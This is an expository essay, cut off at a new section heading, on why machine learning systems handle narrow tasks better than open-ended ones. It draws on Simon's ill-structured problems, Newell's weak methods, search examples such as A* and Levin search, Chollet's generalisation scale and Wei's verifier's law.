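# Why learning systems find open-ended tasks harder than narrow ones

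## What separates a narrow task from an open-ended one

Machine learning programs acquire a skill from data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Their clearest successes have come on narrow tasks, such as playing chess or telling cats from dogs in photographs. In a narrow task, people fix the goal, the allowed steps and the test of success before the system starts. In an open-ended task, such as planning a research project or keeping a small firm in business, the solver must settle at least part of this itself.

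In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Roitblat (2025) recounts in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that by the end of the 1960s most researchers had put that programme aside and were solving specific problems one at a time. Machines can now do a far wider range of tasks, but researchers still disagree about why open-ended ones are harder.

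Tasks range from narrow to open-ended. A navigation program finds the shortest route between two addresses on a map, a translation program turns a Chinese sentence into English, and an architect designs a house for a family. Each must produce something that somebody wants, but they start with very different amounts of help.

### Simon's six criteria

The usual vocabulary for this difference comes from Simon, who was both an economist and one of the authors of the first problem-solving programs. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, counted a problem as well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics, and as ill structured where it lacks them. In plain words they are:

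1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can carry it out.
2. Some scheme of description covers the starting situation, the goal, and every situation in between that the solver might reach or consider. Simon's name for such a scheme is a problem space.
3. The scheme also covers the moves from one situation to another, both those that the rules permit and those that a solver might merely contemplate.
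4. Anything the solver could come to know about the problem fits into a scheme of this kind.
5. If the task involves acting on the physical world, the scheme predicts the effect of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this holds in practice as well as in principle, with an affordable amount of computation and of searching for information.

Simon did not offer the list as a formal definition. How much computation is practical depends on the computer, so a problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another.

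Route-finding fits the criteria for a narrow task very well. The junctions are the situations, the roads are the moves, and total distance provides a way to compare any two routes. Algorithms known since the 1950s find a route and guarantee that no shorter one exists. Route-finding meets the fourth and fifth criteria less clearly. A resident may know that a bridge floods after rain, which the map has no way to record, and a driver who meets a closed road learns that the map was wrong. But neither point matters if the task is only to find a route on the map, rather than to make the journey.

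Translation is a less clear case. The possible answers are easy to describe, since they are all strings of words, but translation fails the first criterion. A sentence usually has many perfect translations, which differ in wording and order, and no rule picks out the correct ones. Some of what a translator might need to know, such as whether the speaker was joking, also doesn't fit into a scheme set out in advance. For a long time, the only way to test a translation system was to ask people to judge its output. That could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to know each day whether the previous day's change had helped.

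In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a mechanical substitute. Professional translators first produce one or more reference translations of each test sentence. A program then counts how many of the machine's words, word pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in the references. A candidate gets credit for a repeated word only as often as that word occurs in a single reference. The nonsense output "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", therefore scores 2 out of 7 on single words and not 7 out of 7. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of matching sequences of one to four words over the whole test set, then

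BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the machine's text is longer than the references, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with c the length of the machine's text and r that of the closest references. Output half as long as it should be thus keeps only about 37% of its score.

Papineni and colleagues compared the score with human ratings of three commercial programs and two human translators. The correlation was 0.99 for ten native English speakers, who judged fluency, and 0.96 for ten native Chinese speakers. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only five data points and a wide gap between the people and the programs. The score also put the two closest programs in the same order as the judges did, which is more impressive.

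The score is still a proxy for translation quality. A human translator scored only 0.3468 against four references, because good translators choose different words. The score matches human opinion on average over many sentences but can be badly wrong on any one of them. For example, a fluent translation that shares no words with the references gets zero. The method also still requires human effort, which, as Papineni (2002) pointed out in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, shifts from expert judges to the translators who write the references. Even so, scores like this, together with large collections of sentences paired with their translations for programs to learn from, made translation close to a narrow task.

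Researchers have never fully trusted the substitute, either. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking for machine translation's main annual competition in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality score to choose among them. The official ranking was based on human evaluation, which they considered more reliable. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators did this evaluation. The systems translated whole documents of several paragraphs instead of single sentences, which restored some of the context that the narrow version of the task had removed.

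House design fails nearly every test of a narrow task. At the outset, the architect has no way to test whether a house is successful. The client mentions a family size, some rooms and a budget, which the architect, in Simon's account, multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody could list all the possible designs, which include geodesic domes and A-frames, in materials from reinforced concrete to camel hide and ice. Plans and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably did not intend. Some relevant information turns up only late in the work, almost by accident.

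All this assumes that the architect is trying to be original. An architect who reuses a standard plan has a much narrower task, even though the client made the same request.

### Where the structure comes from

Simon argued that problems as the world presents them are ill structured, and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". Even chess illustrates this. A best move exists in principle, but no computer can search far enough to identify it, so a program looks for the move that scores highest on an approximate estimate of the position. Somebody has replaced the problem of finding the best move with a more tractable one. Programs that now beat every human player still rely on estimates, so their success does not contradict his argument.

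On this view, narrow and open-ended are the ends of a scale, and a task can move along it. The architect breaks the design of a house into smaller problems that are well structured, though the design as a whole remains ill structured. The architect divides the house into floor plan and structure, structure into supports, roofing and utilities, and utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. The heating problem is then how to keep rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, which the architect can solve with an engineer's handbook.

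The mechanism Simon proposed for this has two parts that take turns. One solves the immediate small problem. The other detects features of the situation, retrieves related information from a large memory, and changes the problem accordingly. The weakness is that the pieces interact, so a later decision may undo an earlier one unnoticed. When the British navy designed a battleship, about fourteen departments contributed to the final arrangements and resolved their conflicting requirements at round-table conferences. Simon thought none of this required new concepts. Forty years later, in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2015) agreed that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but added that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

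Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into supplying structure, but he rejected the objection that the people who prepare a problem have done the real thinking and the machine only finishes the job. He quoted an answer that he and Newell had given. If the objection were true, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since the later ones could reuse its structure. This answer seems right, but it only establishes that work remains after the preparation, not that a machine could do the preparing.

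### What people prepare for a learning system

Programmers wrote the structure into Simon's programs, whereas a learning system gets much of its structure from how people set up its training. The system, or model, contains many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them until the output improves. The examples used to make these changes are the training data. They come from a distribution, which describes which cases turn up and how often. For example, a camera in a Norwegian forest will supply many pictures of moose and none of zebras.

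In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph or the English translation of a Chinese sentence. Pretraining on text, the first stage in building a large language model such as those behind current chatbots, uses no labels. The model predicts the next word of an existing document, and training compares the prediction with the actual word. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. In all three, something outside the model fixes what counts as success before learning begins, which amounts to Simon's first criterion.

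Roitblat lists who does what in current systems. People contribute seventeen items, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt, while the machine contributes only the adjustment of its parameters. He also cites a 2024 experiment that compared a language model with physicians at diagnosis. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the physicians who could use the model wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat therefore thinks the study compared prompts rather than intelligence.

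The tally is bound to be lopsided because that single entry covers everything the model has learned, including much that nobody could have written down. It also counts only the preparation people do, though machines now do some of it. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that operates software over many steps) for engineering simulations, such as working out how a structure deforms under load. Requests for this work often arrive incomplete, and an agent that goes straight to building the simulation fills the gaps with its own assumptions instead of asking. MarkovSim's agent must first draft a specification of the problem and check it against a checklist before planning and building. It does this preparation within a procedure that people designed. The idea is old. Simon mentioned a program, written with John Hayes, that read simple problems in ordinary English and put them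 into a form a problem solver could use.

There is also evidence that models prepare poorly before trying to solve a problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, examined 192,000 written chains of reasoning from 18 models. The models most often began to build a solution before they had represented the problem, whereas in successful reasoning, both models and people first identified the relevant features and constraints. The researchers then gave models an outline taken from successful attempts. For a moral or practical dilemma, the steps were roughly to identify the values in conflict, list ways to resolve them, and work out what follows from each. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models got worse, which suggests that added structure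 helps only models that can use it. However, measuring accuracy on dilemmas requires some standard for grading the answers, so even these problems had been partly narrowed before the experiment began.

### Degrees of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) provides the most widely used scale for how far a system can go beyond what its makers prepared it for, which is a separate matter from how much structure a task has. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution after seeing many others, as when a program trained on labelled pictures of cats and dogs classifies new pictures. Broad generalisation extends to a whole category of tasks and settings, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme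 generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and the only examples Chollet could cite were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

Programs at the bottom of the scale do not generalise at all, because nothing about their task is uncertain. One example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility. The route-finder is another, since its guarantee holds for every map without it having learned from any of them.

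In 2019, Chollet distinguished situations that are new only to a learning system from those that are also new to its developers. Developers can build their knowledge of the first kind into the system's design or training. He called success in the second kind developer-aware generalisation. When developers know a benchmark's tasks in advance, a high score may reflect their foresight more than the system's flexibility. This distinction has lasted better than his judgement that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, which predates today's language models and cannot settle anything about them.

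Broad generalisation and open-endedness overlap but are not the same. The coffee robot has a fixed goal and an easy test of success, and its task is hard because kitchens vary. House design combines that kind of variety with an open goal. An open-ended task nearly always requires broad generalisation, because the solver's own choices lead to situations that nobody listed beforehand.

### Hard is not the same as open-ended

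Open-endedness is distinct from difficulty. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for visual analysis, notes that people usually regard ill structured problems as more challenging, but that well structured ones can be difficult too. For example, mathematicians may fail to prove a conjecture for a century, yet a mechanical checker can tell a correct formal proof from a faulty one. A child building a spaceship from toy bricks, by contrast, has an open-ended task but little difficulty with it.

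Machines can do very well on hard tasks whose results can be checked. Li and colleagues list among language models' feats a proof, credited to OpenAI in 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. They set this beside the models' failures at multiplication. If difficulty itself were the obstacle, one would expect models to multiply correctly and fail at the proof.

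The separation is not perfect. Simon observed that a mathematician may prove a theorem using an analogy or notation from outside the original system, which a search confined to that system would never find. Checking the proof is then well structured, but finding it is less so. Roitblat gives the example of a chessboard with two squares of the same colour removed from opposite corners, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one after another takes a very long time. Someone who notices that every domino covers one square of each colour can see immediately that the answer is no, because the colours are no longer equal in number.

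### What it means to lack information about methods

A common explanation for this is that we lack information about which methods to pursue. That can mean two things, and people often shift from one to the other when they argue about it.

On one reading, the solver lacks the information. When it faces a new task, it does not know whether to search, split the problem up, look for an analogy or gather facts. This claim is about what happens during a task, and experiments can provide evidence about it. For example, Li and colleagues gave models an outline and measured the change.

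On the other reading, the researchers lack the information, because they do not know which line of research would produce a general system. Simon thought in 1973 that the necessary concepts were already available. Roitblat believes that general intelligence will require discoveries nobody has made, and that building it is itself an ill-structured problem, with no list of possible moves and no way to measure how far researchers are from the goal. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects arguments for the pessimistic view, mostly about deep learning and reinforcement learning, but does not define "current methods" precisely.

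The two kinds of ignorance can come apart. Researchers might hit on a training recipe whose product chooses its methods well, without being able to say how it does so. They might also understand perfectly well what a solver lacks and have no idea how to supply it. The explanations on offer for the gap between narrow and open-ended tasks mostly concern the solver, and there are six main ones:

- The solver lacks information about which methods suit a new problem, and falls back on what Newell called weak methods, which apply widely but work slowly.
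- Learning depends on reliable feedback, and open-ended tasks give little of it.
- No learner is general without built-in assumptions, and assumptions that suit one family of tasks can mislead on another.
- Present systems learn too little from each experience, and so cope badly where experience is scarce.
- Acting in unfamiliar situations is harder than predicting, because a system's own actions take it away from the data it learned from.
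- Broad training and scale are enough, and the gap will close as systems grow and train on a wider range of tasks.

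## The view that information about methods is missing

According to Simon, Allen Newell defined ill structured problems in 1969 as those for which only weak methods exist. Weak methods apply widely because they assume little about a problem, while strong methods assume a great deal and are fast where their assumptions hold. By this definition, a problem stops being ill structured when somebody finds a strong method for it, even if the problem itself hasn't changed.

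On this view, open-ended tasks are hard because learning systems lack information about which methods to pursue. People have studied navigation and chess for long enough to know what works, and have built that knowledge into programs. Nobody has done the same for planning a new research project, so a system planning one must fall back on general-purpose methods.

### Generality and power

Newell wanted a theory that would cover every problem-solving method in AI. According to Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, his main goal was to clarify how a method's generality relates to its power. Generality is the range of problems a method applies to, and power is how efficiently it solves them. For example, the formula for quadratic equations gives the answer in a few steps but is useless for most other problems. Trying whole numbers one at a time will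 eventually solve any equation that has a whole-number solution, but it may take a very long time.

One well-known weak method is means-ends analysis. It was the main method of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, illustrate it with a traveller at a university in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The first step is to find the difference between the present situation and the goal, which is more than 2,000 miles. The next is to choose the action that most reduces it, a flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport, so getting a ticket and reaching the airport become new problems, and the same steps are applied to each.

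This procedure isn't specific to travel, and GPS applied it to a variety of problems. But GPS needed a lot of information before it could start. Simon lists a test for the goal, terms for describing situations, the available actions, the kinds of difference that matter, and a table of which actions reduce which differences. A person had to write the table, which amounts to advice about what to try.

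Even with such advice, weak methods often failed. Sacerdoti (1981), in *Problem Solving Tactics*, judged them inadequate in practice for any problem of real complexity. They did especially badly on goals with several parts, because a planner usually had no basis for choosing which part to start with. If it chose a bad order, it could spend a long time searching for a sequence of actions that did not exist.

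Sacerdoti catalogued ways to improve planning, most of which worked by adding knowledge. For example, a robot that needs to reach a certain room can use a route-finding program and a diagram of which rooms connect, instead of reasoning from general principles about doors and movement. This is much faster, but the planner must also recognise that it has a route-finding problem. Information about methods therefore includes when each method applies, as well as the methods themselves.

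### Moving knowledge from the test into the generator

Newell regarded all methods as improvements on the simplest one, generate-and-test, in which a generator produces candidate solutions and a test accepts or rejects them. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon said that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. The difficulty is that people can often test for something they have no idea how to construct. Checkmate is easy to recognise, for example, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning chess moves.

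Bennett and Dietterich studied how a program of this kind can become more efficient. Their main idea was test incorporation, which means changing the generator so that everything it produces already satisfies part of the test. To solve x + 3 = 10, for example, a naive program generates whole numbers and substitutes each one into the equation. A programmer who knows some algebra can rearrange the equation and write a generator that produces only 7. The program then needs no test, because the knowledge that was in the test is now in the generator.

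The improved program is less flexible because it can only produce 7. The naive program can solve a different equation with just a new test, since the same generator of whole numbers works for both equations. The two programs are a small example of Newell's trade-off, and they show fairly precisely what makes a method strong.

Most search programs build candidates step by step. A chess program, for instance, builds a game move by move instead of generating entire games and checking which ones it won. Bennett and Dietterich showed that several familiar methods differ only in how a program chooses what to extend next. If it always extends the partial solution it added most recently, the result is depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to the end before trying another. If it prefers steps that bring the situation closer to the goal, the result is means-ends analysis, which uses part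 of the test to guide the generator.

They hoped to derive every method in this way, but simple hill climbing was an exception. It moves to a neighbouring candidate whenever that one is better and stops when no neighbour is. It reliably finds the best candidate only if there is a single peak and no flat stretches on the way up. The test only judges candidates and the generator only produces them, so neither contains this information. Whether there is a single peak depends on how the available moves relate to the scores. Somebody has to work this out before trusting the method, which is different from moving existing knowledge around.

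A complete statement of a problem may imply everything needed to choose a good method, but the solver can still fail to work it out. This complicates the claim that information about methods is missing. Bennett and Dietterich also found that the trade-off between generality and power is weaker than it first appears. A generator that builds solutions out of parts can use many more kinds of knowledge than one that draws whole candidates at random. Generality therefore depends on how well a program divides into separate parts, and dividing it well can make a method more powerful without tying it to one problem.

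### How much a piece of information can save

The strongest evidence for this view is the number of attempts that information about methods can save. Bennett and Dietterich used a safe with a well-made combination lock as their standard example of pure generate-and-test. The safe-cracker cannot inspect the mechanism, and a failed attempt rules out only one combination, so the only possible improvement is to avoid trying the same combination twice. A six-digit lock has 1,000,000 combinations, and in the worst case the safe-cracker must try them all.

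Now suppose the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. The thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, then the second, and so on, which takes at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries. There are still a million combinations, but the thief now has six small problems instead of one large one. The clicks only help a thief who knows what they mean. One who hears them but keeps trying combinations in numerical order may still need a million attempts.

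A second example involves finding a route. A robot on an open grid can move one square at a time to the north, south, east or west, and its goal is ten squares due east. Breadth-first search, which uses no information about where the goal is, examines squares in order of their distance from the start. There are 4d squares at a distance of exactly d steps, so the number within nine steps, including the start, is

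1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 181.

The search examines all 181 and then up to 40 more that are ten steps away, for a total of up to 221.

The A* method, which dates from 1968, also uses an estimate of the remaining distance. For each square, it adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to the estimated number remaining, h, and it examines the square with the lowest total next. On an open grid, a good estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal. Three squares east of the start, g is 3 and h is 7, and the total is 10, as it is for every square on the direct line to the goal. One square north of the start, g is 1 and h is 11, so the total is 12. A* therefore examines only the 11 squares on the line, including the start and the goal.

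This example is favourable. If the goal were five squares east and five north, all 36 squares in the block between start and goal would have a total of 10, and A* might examine from 11 to 36 of them, depending on how it broke ties. A long wall across the direct line would force it to examine many more. It would still find a shortest route, because the estimate never exceeds the true distance. If the estimate were sometimes too high, A* could return a longer route than necessary. The savings thus depend on the information being correct, or at least wrong in a way that still leads to a shortest route.

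The most general form of the argument comes from the mathematician Leonid Levin, who described a procedure known as universal search in 1973. It applies to any problem for which a program can check proposed solutions. The procedure runs every possible program, but gives each one a different share of the computing time. A program is a string of bits, or zeros and ones, and each additional bit halves the share. A program p with a length of l(p) bits therefore gets about 1 part in 2^l(p) of the time. If it would take t(p) steps to produce a solution and have it checked, universal search finds the solution within roughly

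2^l(p) × t(p) steps.

Suppose the shortest suitable program is 40 bits long. The multiplier is then 2^40, or about 10^12. Each bit of correct advice halves the search, so advice that fixes 20 of the bits reduces the multiplier to 2^20, or about 10^6. If the program takes a thousand steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need up to about 13 days without the advice and about one second with it.

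Universal search is as general as a method can be for problems with a usable test, and it requires no insight. It is impractical because we don't know which program to run. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, so the search cannot feasibly find a program of realistic length unless it starts with an enormous amount of advice. Bad advice can also make the search fail, because if even one of the 20 fixed bits is wrong, it will never try the intended program.

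### What researchers do not know

Researchers also search for methods, and they too can lack information about where to look. They might have learned from Newell's theory which methods suit which problems, but Bennett and Dietterich noted that few people had adopted it. Ohlsson (2012) recounts in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that the approach Newell and Simon founded dominated the psychology of problem solving for over thirty years, but stopped driving research on complex thinking in the early 1990s.

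Without a theory, a field can still progress by trial and error if it has a good way to measure success, as translation researchers did with BLEU. Researchers have had no agreed score for generality, so someone who improves a system's results on one task cannot easily tell whether the new method is a step towards broad competence or only a better way of doing that task.

In 2019, Chollet tried to provide the missing feedback signal with a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, for comparing systems with one another and with people. Each puzzle shows at least two pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

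Roitblat doubts that this or any benchmark can measure how general a system's method is, because a correct answer does not show how the system reached it. He argues that a developer could pass the test without any reasoning by the machine, by generating the possible grid patterns, paying people to label them with the rules they might illustrate, and training a model to repeat the labels. This scheme is doubtful in practice, because a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours has 10^900 possible patterns. It would work only if the puzzles drew on a very limited stock of ideas. His logical point still holds, since a high score shows that a system has some method for passing the test, but not whether that method would work on other tasks.

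He also raises a deeper problem. A scale of progress makes sense only if researchers can approach general intelligence gradually, but the necessary discoveries might do nothing useful until all of them are in place. Researchers could not then use a score to guide their search, just as the thief gets no help from a lock that does not click. This is possible, but the history of language models counts somewhat against it. Researchers trained these models to predict the next word, which is not a measure of generality, and still got systems that can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier ones. A rough proxy can evidently help researchers find general methods, even when nobody designed it for that purpose.

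### Who supplied the information

If information about methods makes tasks easy, it matters who provides it. Roitblat argues that people supply most of the structure of the problems AI solves, and calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt".

Roitblat's best illustration is the Bongard problem, which shows two sets of six simple drawings. The task is to name the feature that all the drawings in the first set share and those in the second set lack. It could be almost any visual relationship. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a simplified version, in which it saw five drawings from each set and chose which of two further drawings belonged with the first set. He had already trained the network on a million images built from 24 basic types of shape. The network did passably, but Kharagorgiev had turned an open question into a choice between two pictures. Roitblat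 therefore credits most of the intelligence to him.

The argument is persuasive for that case but less so for neural networks in general, because they develop internal features during training that no programmer specified.

Roitblat makes a stronger claim about insight, using an analogy from Craig Kaplan and Simon. Someone looking for a diamond in a large dark room can grope along the floor or search for the light switch. Roitblat thinks that current models can do either, but cannot switch between them unless their designers have built in both. He also says that models can report insights that people have published, but could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows. If the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations credited to OpenAI in 2026 is correct, it is hard to reconcile with that last claim. But people had posed the question long before and agreed on what would count as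 a proof, so the example does not refute his wider claim about structure.

### Simon's reply

Simon denied that giving a problem its structure needs any new kind of process. In Simon's account of the architect, the structure comes out of memory a little at a time, roughly as follows:

1. The client states a few requirements, and the architect derives some overall specifications from them, such as the floor area.
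2. The task of designing a house calls up a list of matters to settle early, including the site, the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. It also calls up a general order of work that the architect learned in training.
3. Each decision acts as a cue for the next, until the architect reaches a single component such as the heating.
4. Memory or a handbook supplies the requirements for that component, such as how quickly heat escapes through the walls. It also supplies the options, in the form of various fuels and ways to distribute the heat.
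5. The heating is now a well structured problem, and a program like GPS could work on it.
6. The solution changes the design, which cues further memories, and the cycle begins again.

Simon argues that a problem solver works on one thing at a time and can use only a few pieces of information at any moment, so the architect does not collect all the relevant knowledge at the start and then solve a single well structured problem. Nearly everything in a large memory is irrelevant to the current step. Even if all the relevant facts were in one place, the solver would still have to find the right one when it was needed, and the problem would still seem to an observer to keep changing.

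The order of the steps affects the result. An architect who designs the front of the house before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. A good order also divides the work into parts that are as independent as possible, which limits the damage when one decision interferes with another. Much of an architect's skill is therefore knowing what to do and when, which is the kind of information Newell thought was missing from ill structured problems.

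Simon extended the account to a robot moving through the real world. The robot's internal picture of its surroundings is bound to be incomplete, and its actions will have effects it did not predict. But it can use its observations as the architect uses memory, to keep revising the problem so that it always faces a well structured one. Simon concluded that ill structured problems might differ from well structured ones only in the size of the store of relevant knowledge.

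Simon's reply only partly conflicts with this view. He agreed that machines lacked knowledge, though he rejected the idea that they lacked some unknown type of thinking. He said the programs of his day had lacked a very large memory to draw on, but admitted that nobody had much experience of building one and that unexpected difficulties might emerge.

In 1975, Newell and his colleagues set out to build systems with very large numbers of rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". They soon decided that the only practical way to add so many rules was to instruct the system instead of programming each one. Laird and Rosenbloom, who both worked on the project, report that none of the resulting systems could take general instructions and none reached a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". Simon said nothing about how to fill the memory, so one failed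 project does not refute him, but it shows how much his account left to be done. Language models, which absorb descriptions of methods from vast amounts of text, may come closer to the memory he had in mind.

A second difficulty is that a solver can retrieve only knowledge that already exists. The architect has categories such as floor plan and heating because earlier architects found them useful, but a solver with a truly new problem has to invent its own. Three years after Simon's paper, Newell and Simon wrote that how a system constructs a suitable description of a problem and a suitable set of moves was still at the frontier of research. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that GPS had never dealt with this question directly.

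The way a problem is described can greatly affect how hard it is to solve. Newell and Simon studied the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver knows that D is 5. Laird and Rosenbloom note that the puzzle becomes easier if the solver also keeps track of the carries and of which digits are odd or even. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T is 0 and 1 is carried to the next column. That column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R must be odd. A solver that only assigns digits to letters and checks the sum cannot express this fact, and a memory full of such attempts would not contain it.

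### Whether this explains the difficulty or only redescribes it

Levin's result supports this view but also suggests an objection to it. For any problem that has a solution, some program will produce it, so any failure can be attributed to missing information about which program to run. Because this claim fits every possible failure, it does not explain why a system failed in a particular case. People also face unfamiliar problems without being told which methods to use, and they find out by experimenting, reading and asking. A better learner would do the same. The question is then why present systems do not acquire this information, and the answer might have little to do with methods.

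Douglas Lenat built a program that tried to acquire information about methods. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he defines a heuristic as knowledge that suggests promising actions or warns against unpromising ones, and he insists that a useful heuristic must specify when it applies. For example, "Combine two operations and study the result" leads to an explosion of possibilities. It becomes useful with conditions attached, such as that both operations have already proved valuable and that the results of one are mostly suitable inputs for the other.

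Lenat's program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics and about a hundred initial concepts from set theory. One heuristic was to take an operation with two inputs of the same kind and study what happens when the inputs are equal. This turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. In a run of a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of which Lenat considered reasonable. It arrived at the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It then made little progress in more advanced number theory.

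Lenat concluded that heuristics become less useful as a field develops. The rules that suited sets did not suit the new concepts AM had created, and it had no rules made for those. He proposed that a program should study heuristics like any other subject, using the ones it has to look for better ones. If this works, a system can supply missing information about methods itself. But AM started with 243 rules that Lenat had chosen, and it stopped being productive at about the point where it needed rules he had not supplied. This is some evidence that missing information limited AM, but it is equally consistent with AM being a poor learner.

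The two locks help to separate these possibilities. When a lock is silent, each failed attempt rules out only one combination in a million, so no learner can beat exhaustive search by learning from its failures. Missing information is a real explanation here, because greater ability would not make up for it, whereas a thief who knows that many owners use a date of birth will do far better. When the lock clicks, the information is available to anyone who pays attention, and a thief who still takes a million tries has failed to learn. Many open-ended tasks combine the two situations. The owner of a small shop finds out within weeks which goods sell, but may never find out whether a different location would have been better.

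The view also implies that supplying information about methods should improve performance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlines of successful reasoning helped the strongest models, most of all on the least structured problems. The weaker models got worse, so they lacked more than information. Decades earlier, *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) described a way to organise a program so that its knowledge of a task produces suitable search behaviour, without anybody selecting a method. Bennett and Dietterich report that Laird and Newell expected this approach to reach a similar limit, breaking down once the knowledge became complex enough, but did not know where that limit lay.

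The argument has another gap, because better methods cannot settle what counts as success. The lock, the grid and universal search each come with a test for success, and a good method helps the solver pass it sooner. In an open-ended task, the test may be unsettled. An architect who knows the right methods can quickly design a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees, but those methods do not establish whether the family will enjoy living in the house.

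## The view that reliable feedback is missing

A second explanation is that open-ended tasks lack reliable feedback. Learning systems improve through feedback on which of their outputs were good, so they should do best where outputs are easy to check accurately. A chess program gets a clear result as soon as the game ends. A team that plans a research project may wait years to learn whether the plan was sound, and experts may still disagree about it then. On this view, better methods would not be enough, because the system would have no reliable way to identify which of them had worked.

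### Perfect judges exist only in narrow areas

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares AlphaZero, a program that became very strong at chess by playing against itself, with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. Both end up knowing more, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero can do this because its simulator of the game detects checkmate, and so provides unlimited correct feedback. Proof assistants, which check every step of a formal proof, do the same for mathematics. But mathematicians built most of their subject before proof assistants existed. Byrnes thinks they relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything else they know.

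He argues that AI has perfectly accurate external judges only in narrow areas, such as board games, video games, formal proofs and programming problems with tests. Military strategy, law, macroeconomics and running a business have no such judge. People apply the same discernment to all of these, and it can improve with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

Discernment affects how much a learner gets out of evidence, though the learner still needs the evidence. Evolution by natural selection has no discernment and keeps whatever survives, so it needs an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Scientists use judgement to decide which experiments are worth doing. Byrnes points out that in any field, some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement.

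### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) turns a similar observation into a rule. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, and anyone can see whether a website works, even if it took a team of engineers years to build. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes about as much work as doing. Some tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

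According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check gives a graded score, which makes it possible to rank solutions to the same problem.

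One of Wei's examples, fitting 11 equal-sized hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a sophisticated guess-and-check system, has worked on this task. A computer can measure the outer hexagon almost instantly, and a smaller one is better. Designing a house for a family has hardly any of the five properties. The family may disagree about what they want, they can judge the house only after living in it for years, and the architect cannot build a thousand versions to see which they like.

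People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as the answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for programs that Wei mentions. This is close to Simon's point that problems become well structured through preparation, except that here people prepare the test and leave the solution to the machine.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, as he says, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. A sample that contains almost no hard-to-verify tasks cannot show that they are harder to learn.

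Easy checking is also not enough. A simulated version of the combination lock that does not click has the first four properties, since a program can try any combination instantly and is never wrong about the result. But it lacks the fifth, because every wrong combination scores zero, so a learner may still need a million attempts.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

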